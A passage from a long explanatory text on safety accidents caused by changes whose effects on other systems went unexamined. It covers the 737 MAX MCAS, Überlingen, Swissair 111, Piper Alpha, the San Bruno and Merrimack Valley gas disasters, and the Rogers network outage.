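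The last assumption was that pilots did not need to know about MCAS. Boeing had designed the MAX so that pilots qualified on the previous 737 could switch to it after lectures or a computer course, without simulator training. The assumption was more defensible when MCAS activated only in extreme manoeuvres and barely moved the stabiliser.

### Who knew about the enlargement

The MAX programme's general manager and its chief project engineer approved the redesign at a leadership review on 30 March 2016. The chief project engineer later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had not known MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a pilot's slow reaction had produced a catastrophic result in the simulator. He was responsible for the aircraft's design, testing and certification, but engineers reported to the heads of their own specialities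 rather than directly to him.

A few hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed an FAA official asking for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. He wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated far outside normal flight. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about the redesign. Both managers who had approved it thought somebody should have told him.

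This decision also affected the FAA board that assessed pilot training. The board was not fully aware of what MCAS did, in part because the draft manual no longer described it, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the board could not properly judge what training pilots needed. Even airlines that had heard of MCAS had old information. Boeing had described it to Southwest Airlines in 2014, two years before enlarging the system.

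Boeing said little about MCAS partly for commercial reasons. Minutes of a 2013 meeting show that Boeing employees worried that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name internally but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which also moves the stabiliser automatically. A Boeing employee authorised to act on the FAA's behalf agreed. Boeing replied in 2020 that its staff had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators by name and had called it new. The committee accepted that some communications had done so. Even so, the minutes make it hard to see the classification as an honest mistake like the one made by Chernobyl's planners, who called their test electrical because they thought it was.

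### How separate reviews missed the combined effect

The 737 dates from 1967, and Boeing certified the MAX as a variant of it under the changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101. With some exceptions, the manufacturer must show that the parts it changes, and any areas affected by those changes, meet current requirements, but it does not have to reassess the rest. Without such a rule, altering a galley might require certifying the whole aircraft again.

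The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, which worked well enough for discrete changes but failed for combinations of changes. Boeing had not altered the angle-of-attack sensor, and MCAS did not affect how the sensor worked, so the sensor fell outside the review even though MCAS depended on it completely. The team recommended that reviews also cover "areas affecting a change". This small addition to the wording would have brought the sensor, which failed on both flights, into the review.

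Responsibility for MCAS was also split between two certification plans, one for the stabiliser and the other for the automatic flight controls. The FAA at first kept approval of both safety analyses. It delegated approval of the stabiliser analysis to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected the flight controls analysis because some information was wrong, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently, though it did not object to delegation on this scale in itself, since most aviation authorities delegate.

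The team found that the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment did not describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds. Boeing had not consistently updated the later safety assessment or the *functional hazard assessment*, which lists how each function could fail and how serious each failure would be. No one had adequately reviewed the design assumptions or examined what effects the larger MCAS might have in the cockpit. When House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff asked the chief project engineer how Boeing would tell the FAA about such a change, he mentioned updating the certification plans.

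The FAA uses *issue papers* to settle unusual questions with a manufacturer. The MAX had 88, none of them specifically about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA specialists would probably have demanded one if they had understood the details, because MCAS used the stabiliser to change how heavy the column felt, rather than to trim. It also believed the paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator. The panel already knew about two crashes, so its judgement may be too confident, but whether the stabiliser could overpower the elevator was a standard question for flight-control specialists.

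In its own draft review after the first crash, the FAA found Boeing's documents hard to trace and concluded that an independent reviewer could not have worked out from the safety assessment how MCAS was linked to other systems. It also found no breach of the rules, so a manufacturer could meet the requirements without producing a description that an outsider could check.

### Lion Air, the official replies and the reforms

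Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, published the official inquiry as *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). According to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019), the inquiry found that the design and certification of MCAS did not adequately account for the likelihood of losing control. It also criticised the airline's maintenance, the pilots and a Florida firm that had supplied a component.

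Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that the inquiry listed nine contributing factors, with Boeing as the catalyst. Nobody detected that the sensor was miscalibrated. The aircraft had the same problem on its previous flight and landed safely, but the log did not mention the continuous stick shaker or that the crew had used the runaway stabiliser checklist. According to the finding reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, neither the mechanics in Jakarta nor the next crew had this information. Blaming only the software leaves unexplained why the earlier crew survived the fault. The most likely explanation is that recovery was possible but depended too much on who was flying and what they happened to recognise, which is why designers are supposed to limit the consequences of a mistake.

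MCAS activated more than 20 times on the accident flight. After the crash, Boeing sent pilots a first bulletin, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both gave the runaway stabiliser procedure without mentioning MCAS. Boeing described MCAS in a further message three days later. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people.

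Boeing maintained that it had told the FAA many times that MCAS now operated at low speeds, and that FAA staff had seen it do so on test flights. It also argued that its experts and pilots had considered repeated activation and judged that crews could manage it with familiar techniques. Both statements may be true, but an FAA pilot who watches MCAS work properly learns little about how it behaves with a broken sensor, and Boeing acknowledged in a 2018 presentation that its reasoning about repeated activation was not in the formal certification records.

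The repairs to the aircraft were straightforward. Boeing changed the software so that MCAS operates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the column. FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the redesign. The FAA had allowed the aircraft back into service in November 2020.

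Reforming certification has taken longer. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how those systems can fail. The Act also directed the FAA to re-examine the changed product rule with other countries' authorities. In August 2024, the FAA updated its rule on system safety assessments, using proposals that had been pending since the early 2000s, a delay the Joint Authorities Technical Review had criticized in 2019. Another 2024 rule requires aircraft manufacturers to run a formal safety management system, but as of October 2026, existing manufacturers still have until 2027 to comply.

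The team's most ambitious recommendation was to evaluate every change from the perspective of the whole aircraft, with more effort for changes that have more impact. This is the right aim, but it brings back the problem of screening, because someone has to estimate a change's impact before deciding how thoroughly to evaluate it. Boeing's staff had estimated that the impact of MCAS was small.

### Überlingen: maintenance at the Zurich control centre

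On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner collided near Überlingen, on Lake Constance in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau. The Zurich air traffic control centre, run by the Swiss company Skyguide, was controlling both aircraft.

Skyguide had scheduled a reorganisation of Zurich's upper airspace for that night. According to Aviation Safety Network, this left the radar running in a fallback mode without its main computer, so it could not automatically match the targets on the screen to flights. The visual short-term conflict alert, which warns controllers that two aircraft are getting too close, did not appear. To compensate, the centre increased the minimum distance between aircraft from 5 to 7 nautical miles.

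The larger distance was a sensible precaution, but it helped only if somebody was watching the screen closely. When traffic became light, one of the two controllers went to rest. This left the other with two workstations, a few metres apart, with separate radar screens and radio frequencies. One workstation covered the upper airspace and the other approaches to the small airport at Friedrichshafen, where an aircraft was arriving late.

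Technicians had also taken the centre's main telephone system out of service, and the backup was faulty. The controller repeatedly tried and failed to telephone Friedrichshafen about the late arrival, which kept him away from the screen showing the other two aircraft. Controllers at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe noticed that these were converging, but the same outage stopped them from warning him. RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* explains that they could not reach him by the usual telephone link.

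Skyguide had issued written instructions about the airspace work, but they did not explain which equipment the controllers would lose. The controller on duty did not know that the visual alert was off, so he might reasonably have taken the lack of an alert as a sign that there was no conflict. Losing a warning without knowing it is more dangerous than a blank screen, because the operator has no reason to compensate.

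Both aircraft still had a working TCAS, a device that detects nearby aircraft and instructs the pilots to climb or descend. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, their TCAS instructed them to climb, while the 757's instructed its crew to descend. The Tupolev's pilots followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The maintenance at Zurich had delayed the controller's instruction until it conflicted with the TCAS instruction, even though the work had not affected TCAS itself.

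Flight International's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the German investigators criticised Skyguide rather than the controller, who was alone in a job that needed at least two people. Staffing was probably the easiest problem to fix. A second person could have watched the upper airspace even with the conflict alert and telephones out of service for maintenance. Skyguide might have operated safely with either the maintenance or a single controller, but nobody with authority over both had considered them together for that night.

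### Swissair 111: an entertainment system and a smoke checklist

On 2 September 1998, a Swissair MD-11 flying from New York to Geneva caught fire and crashed off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board. In its 2003 report, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada focused much of its attention on an entertainment network that Swissair had recently added.

Contractors installed the network under a *supplemental type certificate*, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft design. A private company handled the approval using authority delegated by the FAA. Its reviewers treated the network as an add-on, and an entertainment system looks like one because an aircraft can fly without it.

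The first item on the MD-11's checklist for smoke of unknown origin was the CABIN BUS switch, which was meant to cut power to cabin services. Cutting that power might remove the cause if the smoke came from a fault in the cabin wiring. But the installers had connected the entertainment network to a different supply, which the switch did not control. A crew could follow the checklist correctly and believe the cabin equipment had no power while the network was still live. The installation defeated the switch and the checklist without altering either, much as the temporary filter in Kletz's compressor case defeated an unaltered trip.

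The Canadian investigators concluded that the fire on Swissair 111 most likely began above the ceiling near the back of the cockpit, when an electrical arc ignited the covering on some insulation blankets. The covering burned easily, although it had passed the flammability test then in force. Near the probable origin, they found an arc-damaged cable from the entertainment network. They thought this arc was likely associated with the start of the fire, but could not determine whether it came first or whether another wire had failed before it. They established no link between the way the network drew its power and the start or spread of the fire.

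The certification process had still failed. The investigators found that the project's management had not ensured that the system's emergency shutdown arrangements were compatible with the rest of the MD-11. A crew dealing with smoke in the cabin of another aircraft might have needed that switch to work.

### Finding out who depends on a change

The announcements of these changes left out their consequences for safety, so sending them to more people would not have been enough. An FAA official who heard that MCAS had a new operating range would not have learned that its four-second assumption now mattered much more. Zurich's staff had instructions about new airspace sectors, but they needed to know that the conflict alert and the telephones would be off. A description of Swissair's entertainment network could have covered every screen and cable without mentioning the smoke checklist.

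For the MAX, the simplest remedy would have been a list of every analysis that relied on the 0.6-degree limit. Nobody could then have approved 2.5 degrees without asking the people responsible for the hazard rating, the simulator tests and the training decision to review them again. Keeping such a list is tedious on a large aircraft, but it would not have required Boeing's engineers to foresee a new kind of accident, because they knew both the old limit and the new one.

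Zurich needed an equipment notice for that night describing what each controller would lose, with a copy sent to Karlsruhe. It also needed someone with the power to refuse the work unless two controllers stayed at their desks. A better notice alone might not have been enough, since the controller already knew that he was alone and that the radar was degraded.

The review of Swissair's new entertainment system needed someone who knew the MD-11's emergency procedures, or who would at least ask which switches the crew would use to turn the system off. That question takes a few minutes, but a specialist in entertainment systems has little reason to ask it, and the people who wrote the smoke checklist had no reason to attend the review.

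## Industrial investigations: Piper Alpha, San Bruno and Merrimack Valley

On an oil platform, one office issues the permits to work for every crew, partly to keep jobs from conflicting (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). On Piper Alpha in 1988, two permits covered work on the same pump, but nobody compared the jobs. US gas companies use a similar document, a *clearance*, for work on pipelines. At San Bruno in 2010, the clearance for an electrical job did not explain how the job could affect the gas supply. In the Merrimack Valley in 2018, the plans for replacing a gas main left out the pressure-sensing lines attached to it.

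### Two permits for one pump on Piper Alpha

The American company Occidental ran the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, about 110 miles from Aberdeen. The gas it processed gave off a liquid called condensate, mainly propane, which two pumps pushed into the pipeline to shore. Normally one pump ran while the other was on standby. Each had a relief valve to protect it from excess pressure. According to SPE's *Process Safety*, the valves were in a separate module from the pumps, so an operator could stand beside a pump and not know that its valve was missing.

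On 6 July 1988, operators had isolated pump A for maintenance under one permit, and a crew removed its relief valve for testing under another. The crew had not refitted the valve when the day shift ended at 18:00, so they covered the open pipe with a *blind flange*, a metal disc that bolts over the end.

Each permit made sense on its own. The first was for the overhaul of a pump, which operators had isolated from its power and pipework. The overhaul had not started, so if they needed the pump, they could withdraw the permit and reconnect it. The second was for work on a pipe that would hold no pressure while the pump stayed isolated, so a disc over the end seemed enough for one night. But the second job's safety depended on an isolation controlled by the first permit, and neither permit referred to the other.

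At about 21:45 pump B stopped, and the night shift could not restart it, so they turned to pump A. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, concluded that condensate most likely escaped through the blind flange, which the crew had not secured tightly. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* reports that a leak of as little as 30 kg in thirty seconds could have caused the first explosion. The inquiry had to reconstruct these events because little physical evidence remained and none of the platform's senior managers survived. It could conclusively rule out few of the other theories, but many of them required several unlikely events in a row.

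Cullen found that the operators did not know the valve was missing because of failures in the shift handover and in the use of permits, according to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*. An anonymous blog, moonmetrix, is a weak source but gives a plausible account of how this happened. Occidental's procedure required maintenance and operations staff to inspect the site and sign off a permit together. But the operators were busy with their own handover then, so maintenance crews had taken to signing permits and leaving them in the control room or the safety office. The lead operators did not discuss suspended permits with each other at shift changes.

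Occidental's managers could have discovered this habit by watching a handover. The Cullen report criticized them for instead taking the lack of reported problems as a sign that the system was working, according to Oil & Gas Journal. Most shortcuts of this kind cause no trouble for years, so the lack of reports was poor evidence that the system was working.

### How other platforms fed the fire

Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* explains that the platform started production in 1976 primarily as an oil platform and that Occidental later converted it to handle gas as well. Its firewalls could hold back burning oil but not withstand a gas explosion, and the first blast broke through into the oil separation area.

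The platform also received gas from two others, Tartan and Claymore. The textbook *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* describes how a pool of burning oil spread to the deck below and, after 20 minutes, burned through the *riser* that carried the pipeline from Tartan up to the platform. The escaping gas formed a huge jet of flame. More gas lines then failed, one after another.

The Tartan and Claymore platforms shared an oil pipeline to shore with Piper Alpha, and both kept producing oil after Piper Alpha's distress call. Their pressure drove more oil through Piper's broken pipework into the fire. Cullen criticised the managers on both platforms for not shutting down sooner. An earlier shutdown would have given the pool fire less fuel and might have protected the risers for longer, but the gas already in the pipelines would still have taken many hours to empty.

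Diving work had also left the platform without automatic firefighting water. Occidental switched the diesel fire pumps to manual whenever divers were in the water, so that the pumps could not start automatically and suck a diver into an intake. Oil & Gas Journal noted that no other platform did this and that Occidental had continued despite a recommendation to change.

The disaster killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers, according to AIChE's *Piper Alpha case history*. *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) gives an estimated financial loss of £2 billion. The government and the industry accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations, according to FABIG. The most important was that every operator should submit a *safety case*, a document showing that it has identified its major hazards and can control them. Britain made this a legal requirement in 1992. Cullen also wanted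 permit systems to include locks on isolation valves, the kind of barrier that Wolf Creek lacked six years after the disaster.

### The power-supply job at Milpitas

Line 132 was a gas pipeline that ran under San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, from the Milpitas Terminal 39 miles to the south. At the terminal, the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) controlled the pressure in four outgoing lines. Line 132 ruptured after work on the terminal's electrical system.

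PG&E's *Submission of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2011) explains why the crew was there. The terminal had an uninterruptible power supply, which kept the control equipment running for the roughly 30 seconds the standby generators needed to start. The power supply failed during a test on 31 March 2010. A replacement would take four or five months to arrive, so PG&E installed several small commercial units instead. On 9 September, four people were moving the remaining circuits off the old distribution panel, which they planned to replace the next day.

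At 5:22 p.m., two power supplies stopped feeding the terminal's 24-volt instruments, including the transmitters that measured the outgoing gas pressure. Without a pressure signal, the controllers opened the regulating valves, and the pressure rose from about 362 psi. A second set of valves, the monitor valves, ran on gas pressure and did not need the lost power. They began to close at 386 psi, as PG&E had set them to, and limited the downstream pressure to a peak of about 392 psi, but Line 132 burst at 6:11 p.m.

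The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US pipeline accidents, later told California's utility regulator that critical components at Milpitas were vulnerable to single-point failures. The terminal had three working sets of regulating valves and a fourth in reserve, but that redundancy could not help if one electrical fault removed the signals all the valves relied on.

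### What the clearance left out

Work at the terminal required a clearance from PG&E's gas control centre in San Francisco. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011), the clearance form did not identify the equipment that the crew would work on or the equipment that the work would affect. Whoever completed the form indicated that the terminal would not function normally, but did not give the required explanation. The section for the sequence of operations was blank. PG&E had shown that it could write a more detailed clearance in 2008, when it set out every step of a deliberate pressure increase.

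The control centre approved the form anyway. Nearly an hour after the rupture, one of its operators said, "it was a regular scheduled clearance, it wasn't supposed to affect anything." He had misremembered the form, but he would have learned very little from it even if he had remembered it correctly.

The crew had not worked out the effects either. At 3:36 and 4:03 p.m., their technician telephoned the control centre to ask whether the valves on the incoming lines would close if they lost power, and whether the station could go into bypass during the work. The planners should have answered these questions before the job began. When unexpected power losses occurred, the crew began troubleshooting without telling the control centre or stopping to consider the risk. They did not realise that the regulating valves had opened until an operator in San Francisco told them three minutes later.

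That operator had high-pressure alarms, but much of the other information from Milpitas was now false, and the control centre could no longer move some of the valves. The staff could still lower the pressure settings at stations upstream of the terminal, and did so at 5:52 p.m. The NTSB thought that a proper risk assessment could have led them to do this in advance or to lock the regulating valves in position during the work, and either precaution would have been inexpensive.

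The work at Milpitas also hampered the response after the pipe burst. Operators had to distinguish genuine signs of a rupture from bad readings while several of them were dealing with the problems at Milpitas. Staff at another control centre had to alert them to the falling pressure near San Bruno. PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the gas, though the NTSB attributed the delay mainly to poor emergency procedures and to valves that mechanics had to close by hand.

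### The old weld and the pressure rise

The explosion and fire killed eight people, destroyed 38 homes and damaged 70. NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) traced the rupture to a section of pipe that PG&E had installed in 1956. The section consisted of short pieces, one of which had a seam weld that went only partway through the wall. The flaw was visible at the time, and it grew over the following decades until the extra pressure on 9 September broke the pipe.

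That extra pressure was small, a rise of only about 7%. PG&E said that the pressure at the rupture site never exceeded 386 psi, below the line's permitted maximum of 400 psi, and would not have burst an adequately welded pipe. PG&E had an interest in making this argument, but it is hard to fault. The pipe had probably already withstood the pressure at which it failed, because the company had deliberately raised the pressure at the terminal to 400 psi in 2008.

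The electrical work at Milpitas raised the pressure that broke the pipe, but the pipe was vulnerable because of a defective weld. Even if the work had gone perfectly, a growing crack would have remained under a residential street, where another pressure rise could have broken the pipe. The NTSB accordingly put the 1956 installation first in its statement of probable cause, along with the failure of PG&E's inspection programme to find the defect. It also blamed regulators for exempting old pipelines from pressure tests that would probably have exposed the defect. The electrical work appears in the statement only as the source of the pressure increase.

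The clearance still mattered. The planners at Milpitas could not have known about the weld, and the permitted maximum of 400 psi gave them false assurance. When the condition of old equipment is uncertain, it is worth some effort to avoid accidental pressure changes, even those that stay within the permitted limit.

The NTSB recommended that PG&E's clearance procedures require staff to identify the likelihood and consequences of a failure during the work, and to prepare contingency plans. PG&E rewrote the procedures, and the new version, in *NTSB Update January 2013* (2013), also required staff to fill in every field of the application, writing "N/A" where a field did not apply. In March 2013, NTSB (2013) accepted the changes and closed the recommendation.

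### Another PG&E clearance at Kettleman

Eleven years later, a PG&E crew at the Kettleman compressor station in Avenal, California, departed from its clearance, which specified valve positions and vents for the job. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Kettleman Compressor Station (Avenal) Incident Investigation Report* (2025) draws most of its detail from PG&E's own analysis, which the commission found consistent with what it learned at the site.

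The crew had emptied a section of pipework so that a contractor could replace a valve. Two other alterations happened during the work:

- On 8 July 2024, someone closed a different valve, V-56, to replace its stem seal. The clearance required this valve to be fully open, and nobody recorded the change.
- The next morning, the crew was struggling to clear the remaining gas and removed a blind flange to let in more air. PG&E had a procedure for amending a clearance while work was under way, but nobody used it.

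Both steps had a reason, and removing the flange solved the immediate problem because the gas readings became acceptable. On 10 July, however, the crew had to let gas back in and push out the air, which required the pipework to match the clearance. V-56 was only partly open, and the flange was still hanging loose, leaving a 6-inch opening where the clearance showed a half-inch vertical vent.

The hydraulic control on the valve that admitted the gas then failed, so a technician used the pneumatic one, which could not open the valve gradually. A colleague sent him instructions by text message, and he increased the flow three times. Gas shot out of the 6-inch opening, struck another flange 18 inches away and spread in all directions. PG&E suspected that the half-open V-56 had sent more gas toward the opening. The gas ignited as the workers ran. One suffered second- and third-degree burns, two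 others had minor injuries, and PG&E put the property damage at about $1.6 million.

The loose flange seems to have mattered most, because the other two faults would have done much less harm if the gas could have escaped only through a half-inch vent. It was also the easiest fault to find. A worker was standing about 10 feet from the opening when the operation began. Somebody needed to walk along the pipework with the clearance and check each item against it before letting in the gas.

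The regulator concluded that PG&E had probably violated federal requirements to follow its own procedures and to ensure that workers are qualified for their tasks. The San Bruno reforms had improved the documents PG&E wrote before a job, but at Kettleman the document was not updated when the plant changed after approval.

### Sensing lines on an abandoned main in the Merrimack Valley

At Milpitas, the monitor valves kept working because they did not use the failed electrical supply. The gas network in the Merrimack Valley, north of Boston, also had backup pressure regulators, but these took their readings from the same pipe as the primary regulators.

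Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, a subsidiary of the utility company NiSource, was replacing old cast-iron mains in the city of Lawrence with plastic ones. The local low-pressure network supplied homes at about 0.5 pounds per square inch and was fed by a high-pressure main at about 75 pounds per square inch. Wherever the high-pressure main fed the network, a regulator adjusted the flow according to the pressure in a *sensing line*, a small pipe attached to the low-pressure main. If pressure in the low-pressure main fell, the regulator opened further.

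On 13 September 2018, a contractor's crew disconnected a cast-iron main on South Union Street and left it to empty. A new plastic main was now carrying the gas, but the sensing lines for a nearby regulator station were still attached to the old one. As the pressure in the old main fell, the regulators opened to raise it. The gas went into the new main instead, so the measured pressure did not recover, and the regulators opened fully and fed high-pressure gas into the live network. The backup regulators were also responding to the pressure in the old main.

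Homes on a low-pressure network generally have no regulator, so the surge went straight to stoves and boilers. The resulting fires and explosions across Lawrence, Andover and North Andover damaged 131 buildings and destroyed at least five homes. An 18-year-old man died when a chimney fell on the car he was sitting in, and 22 people went to hospital. The company's monitoring centre in Ohio received high-pressure alarms within minutes, but its staff could not close the valves remotely and could only telephone local technicians.

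The NTSB's 2019 report attributed the accident to weak engineering management. The crew had followed the work package, which included no instruction to move the sensing lines. The engineer who prepared the package had not consulted the drawings that showed them. Columbia Gas had a *constructability review*, in which other departments check whether a crew can build a project safely as planned. But the company did not require the meters and regulation department to take part, even though that department's staff looked after the regulators and their sensing lines. The reviewers considered only the pipe replacement, which was sound in itself.

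Columbia Gas used to send a technician to watch the pressure during work of this kind and intervene if it moved the wrong way, which might have caught the mistake. The company had phased this out and could not tell the NTSB why. The practice required only one technician and protected against errors that nobody had thought of, so a better review cannot entirely replace it.

In November 2018, before its final report, the NTSB urged NiSource to have all relevant departments review construction plans, to apply management of change to its gas network, and to monitor pressure continuously during work on mains. NiSource said it would carry out the recommendations. The NTSB also asked Massachusetts to end an exemption that let utilities do engineering work without a licensed professional engineer's approval, and the state changed its law at the end of that year. Of these measures, review by all relevant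 departments addresses the error most directly, because an engineer's approval helps only if that engineer knows, or asks, what is attached to the pipe.

### Opening the wrong pipe at Deer Park

A worker can also affect another system by mistaking it for the one named on the permit. On 10 October 2024, two contract workers at the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, were supposed to open piping on a unit that operators had emptied, but they opened a flange on a neighbouring unit that was running. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the pipe contained about 90% hydrogen sulfide, a highly toxic gas.

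CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Investigation Report on Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release* (2026) reports that more than 27,000 pounds of the gas escaped. One of the workers at the flange died. The gas also drifted into an adjacent unit, where many other contractors were present for a maintenance shutdown, and killed a man who did not know about the release. Another 13 people went to hospital. The refinery suffered no physical damage, but IMPO's *Completely preventable mistake caused fatal refinery accident in Texas* reports a $12.3 million loss from equipment that was out of use.

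The refinery had given the workers no reliable way to recognise the right flange. According to the CSB's findings, reported by AIHA (2026), they looked for a flange with an unlocked locking device because they had often seen this elsewhere on the site. Their inference was reasonable but wrong, and a tag on the correct flange would have made it unnecessary.

The second death also involved a poor decision about where and when to do the work. The CSB found that PEMEX had not adequately assessed the danger of opening equipment in an active unit beside one full of contractors. Opening the correct equipment would also have required that assessment, because a leak could reach people working under different permits. *CSB Publishes PEMEX H2S Release Investigation Report* (Coyle) lists the board's recommendation that the chemical engineers' professional society write guidelines for marking equipment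 before anyone opens it. Such guidelines would make workers less likely to open the wrong equipment, but a refinery would still need to decide whether to postpone the job until the contractors next door had left.

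## Network outages: Rogers, Optus and the patches of November 2026

People call ambulances, hospitals share records and air traffic controllers talk to aircraft over networks that also carry a lot of other traffic. Engineers change these networks constantly, often by editing a few lines of settings. A bad edit can disable services across a whole country within minutes, including services whose staff didn't know that anyone was working on the network.

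### How a deleted filter stopped Rogers

On 8 July 2022, more than 12 million customers of the Canadian company Rogers lost their mobile, home phone and internet services. The outage lasted about 26 hours, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for Canada's telecoms regulator. Hospitals, energy companies, governments and the Interac payment system also lost connections.

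A *router* forwards data by looking up its destination in a table of routes. At Rogers, distribution routers gathered traffic from customers and passed it to core routers, which carried it onward. The mobile and fixed-line networks shared a core. Sharing a core saves money and is common among large operators, but it meant a failure there would stop both networks.

The distribution routers held a list of routes for the whole internet and a much shorter one for Rogers' internal network. A filter controlled which routes passed from the first list to the second. During the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade, staff deleted this filter to clean up the configuration files. Its apparent purpose was to pass on some old addresses, but it also blocked everything else. Without it, the routers' standard settings let the internet routes through. In Kletz's compressed-air case, the position of the breathing-air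 branch also did a second job that nobody had in mind when they changed it.

Staff made the first deletion at 4:43 a.m. The core routers began failing within two minutes, and by 4:58 the flood of routes had exceeded their memory and stopped them from processing traffic.

A limit on how many routes a core router would accept could have prevented this, but Rogers had not set one. It has since added such protection. Such limits need careful design. In November 2023, about 90 routers at the Australian company Optus received more routing information than their preset limits allowed and disconnected themselves from its core network, causing a national outage.

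Rogers also pointed out that its core and distribution routers came from different manufacturers and handled the flood differently. Xona Partners did not accept that this made the two makes incompatible. Many operators use the same combination, and the engineers who run it need to understand both makes.

### The risk rating that fell after earlier successes

Rogers used an algorithm to rate the risk of each change, and the rating determined how much checking the change received. The first change in the upgrade was rated High and later ones Medium. By the sixth phase the rating was Low, because the algorithm lowered its risk ratings when earlier changes had gone well.

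A Low rating meant that a change did not need extra scrutiny, higher-level approval or a laboratory test. The process still included an audit of the settings, which missed the error. Xona Partners concluded that the rating broke with industry norms, under which any change to this kind of filter is high-risk and needs a laboratory test first. A test would probably have exposed the problem if the laboratory routers held a realistic number of internet routes, but with only a handful, the deletion might have looked harmless.

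The algorithm's first mistake was that it treated the phases as repetitions of one job. Five successful phases were some evidence that the team was competent and the schedule workable, but almost none that deleting the filter was safe, because that was a different action that could fail in a different way. The core routers had been unprotected throughout, but nothing in the earlier phases flooded them.

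Even if the sixth phase had been identical to the others, five successes would have justified only a small adjustment. Suppose an engineer's initial estimate carries as much weight as a record of one failure in 100 similar changes. Five more successes make the record one in 105, so the estimated chance of failure falls from 1% to about 0.95%. An engineer who knew nothing at all, and considered every failure rate equally likely, could use Laplace's rule of succession:

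chance of failure next time = (failures + 1) / (trials + 2)

That gives one in seven after five trials with no failures. Neither engineer has grounds for lowering the rating from High to Low. People make a similar mistake in experiments on repeated success, but at Rogers the mistake was built into the procedure, so no individual had to make it each time.

The second mistake concerned the damage a failure could do, which earlier successes don't reduce. Every phase involved a core that carried both networks and their emergency calls, so a failure in the sixth phase could do as much damage as one in the first. That alone should have kept the rating from falling so far, even if the successes showed that a failure was less likely.

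The idea behind the algorithm is sensible. An operator that replaces the same part in the same way at hundreds of sites should not hold a senior review for each one, because reviewers who see too many harmless requests stop reading them. But a later job should get credit for earlier successes only if it repeats the same action on the same type of equipment under similar conditions, which a phase number in a project plan does not establish.

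Rogers has replaced the algorithm. The new one would have classed the deletion as a "restricted" change and rated it High, which would have required a stricter audit and more senior approval. It also allows the rating to be reduced because of a laboratory test, which is a much better reason because the test is of the change staff are about to make. However, the new algorithm is complex, and Xona Partners thought that only experience would show how well it works. Rogers must also put each change in the right category, so its staff still have to recognise what a filter does before they ask to delete it.

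### Repairs that depended on the failed network

Engineers normally log in to distant routers through a management network to read error messages and make repairs. Rogers' management network ran over the same core that had failed. The company's operations centre and other important sites had no backup connection from another provider, so technicians had to travel to the equipment. Most staff also used Rogers phones and home internet, so they could not easily reach one another to organise the repair.

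Xona Partners give these times, some of them approximate:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 04:43 | Staff delete the filter from the first router |
| 04:58 | The core routers can no longer process traffic |
| 05:30 | The incident manager starts a conference call |
| 06:00 | The chief technology officer warns the rival companies Bell and TELUS of possible cyberattacks |
| 06:50 | Staff reach the network operations centre |
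| 08:39 | Rogers notifies the companies that run the 9-1-1 networks |
| 08:54 | Rogers sends its first message to customers |
| about 09:40 | Rogers dispatches other companies' SIM cards to its remote sites |
| about 19:00 | Engineers identify the cause |
| 9 July, 07:00 | The outage ends |

The warning about cyberattacks shows how little the company knew more than an hour after its own staff had triggered the failure. Without the error logs, engineers had to work backwards from the list of recent changes. Rogers had scheduled several configuration changes for that night and never confirmed to the reviewers exactly how many. The incident team suspected two of them and had to decide which to reverse. At first they concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, instead of the distribution routers that were flooding them.

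Making several changes in one night exposes customers to only one period of risk, but it weakens rollback, which people usually cite to justify skipping a test. Engineers can roll back quickly only if they can still reach the equipment and know which change to undo. Rogers's engineers had lost access and were unsure which change to undo. Rogers also had not set its routers to restore an earlier configuration automatically, although it is unclear whether that would have worked.

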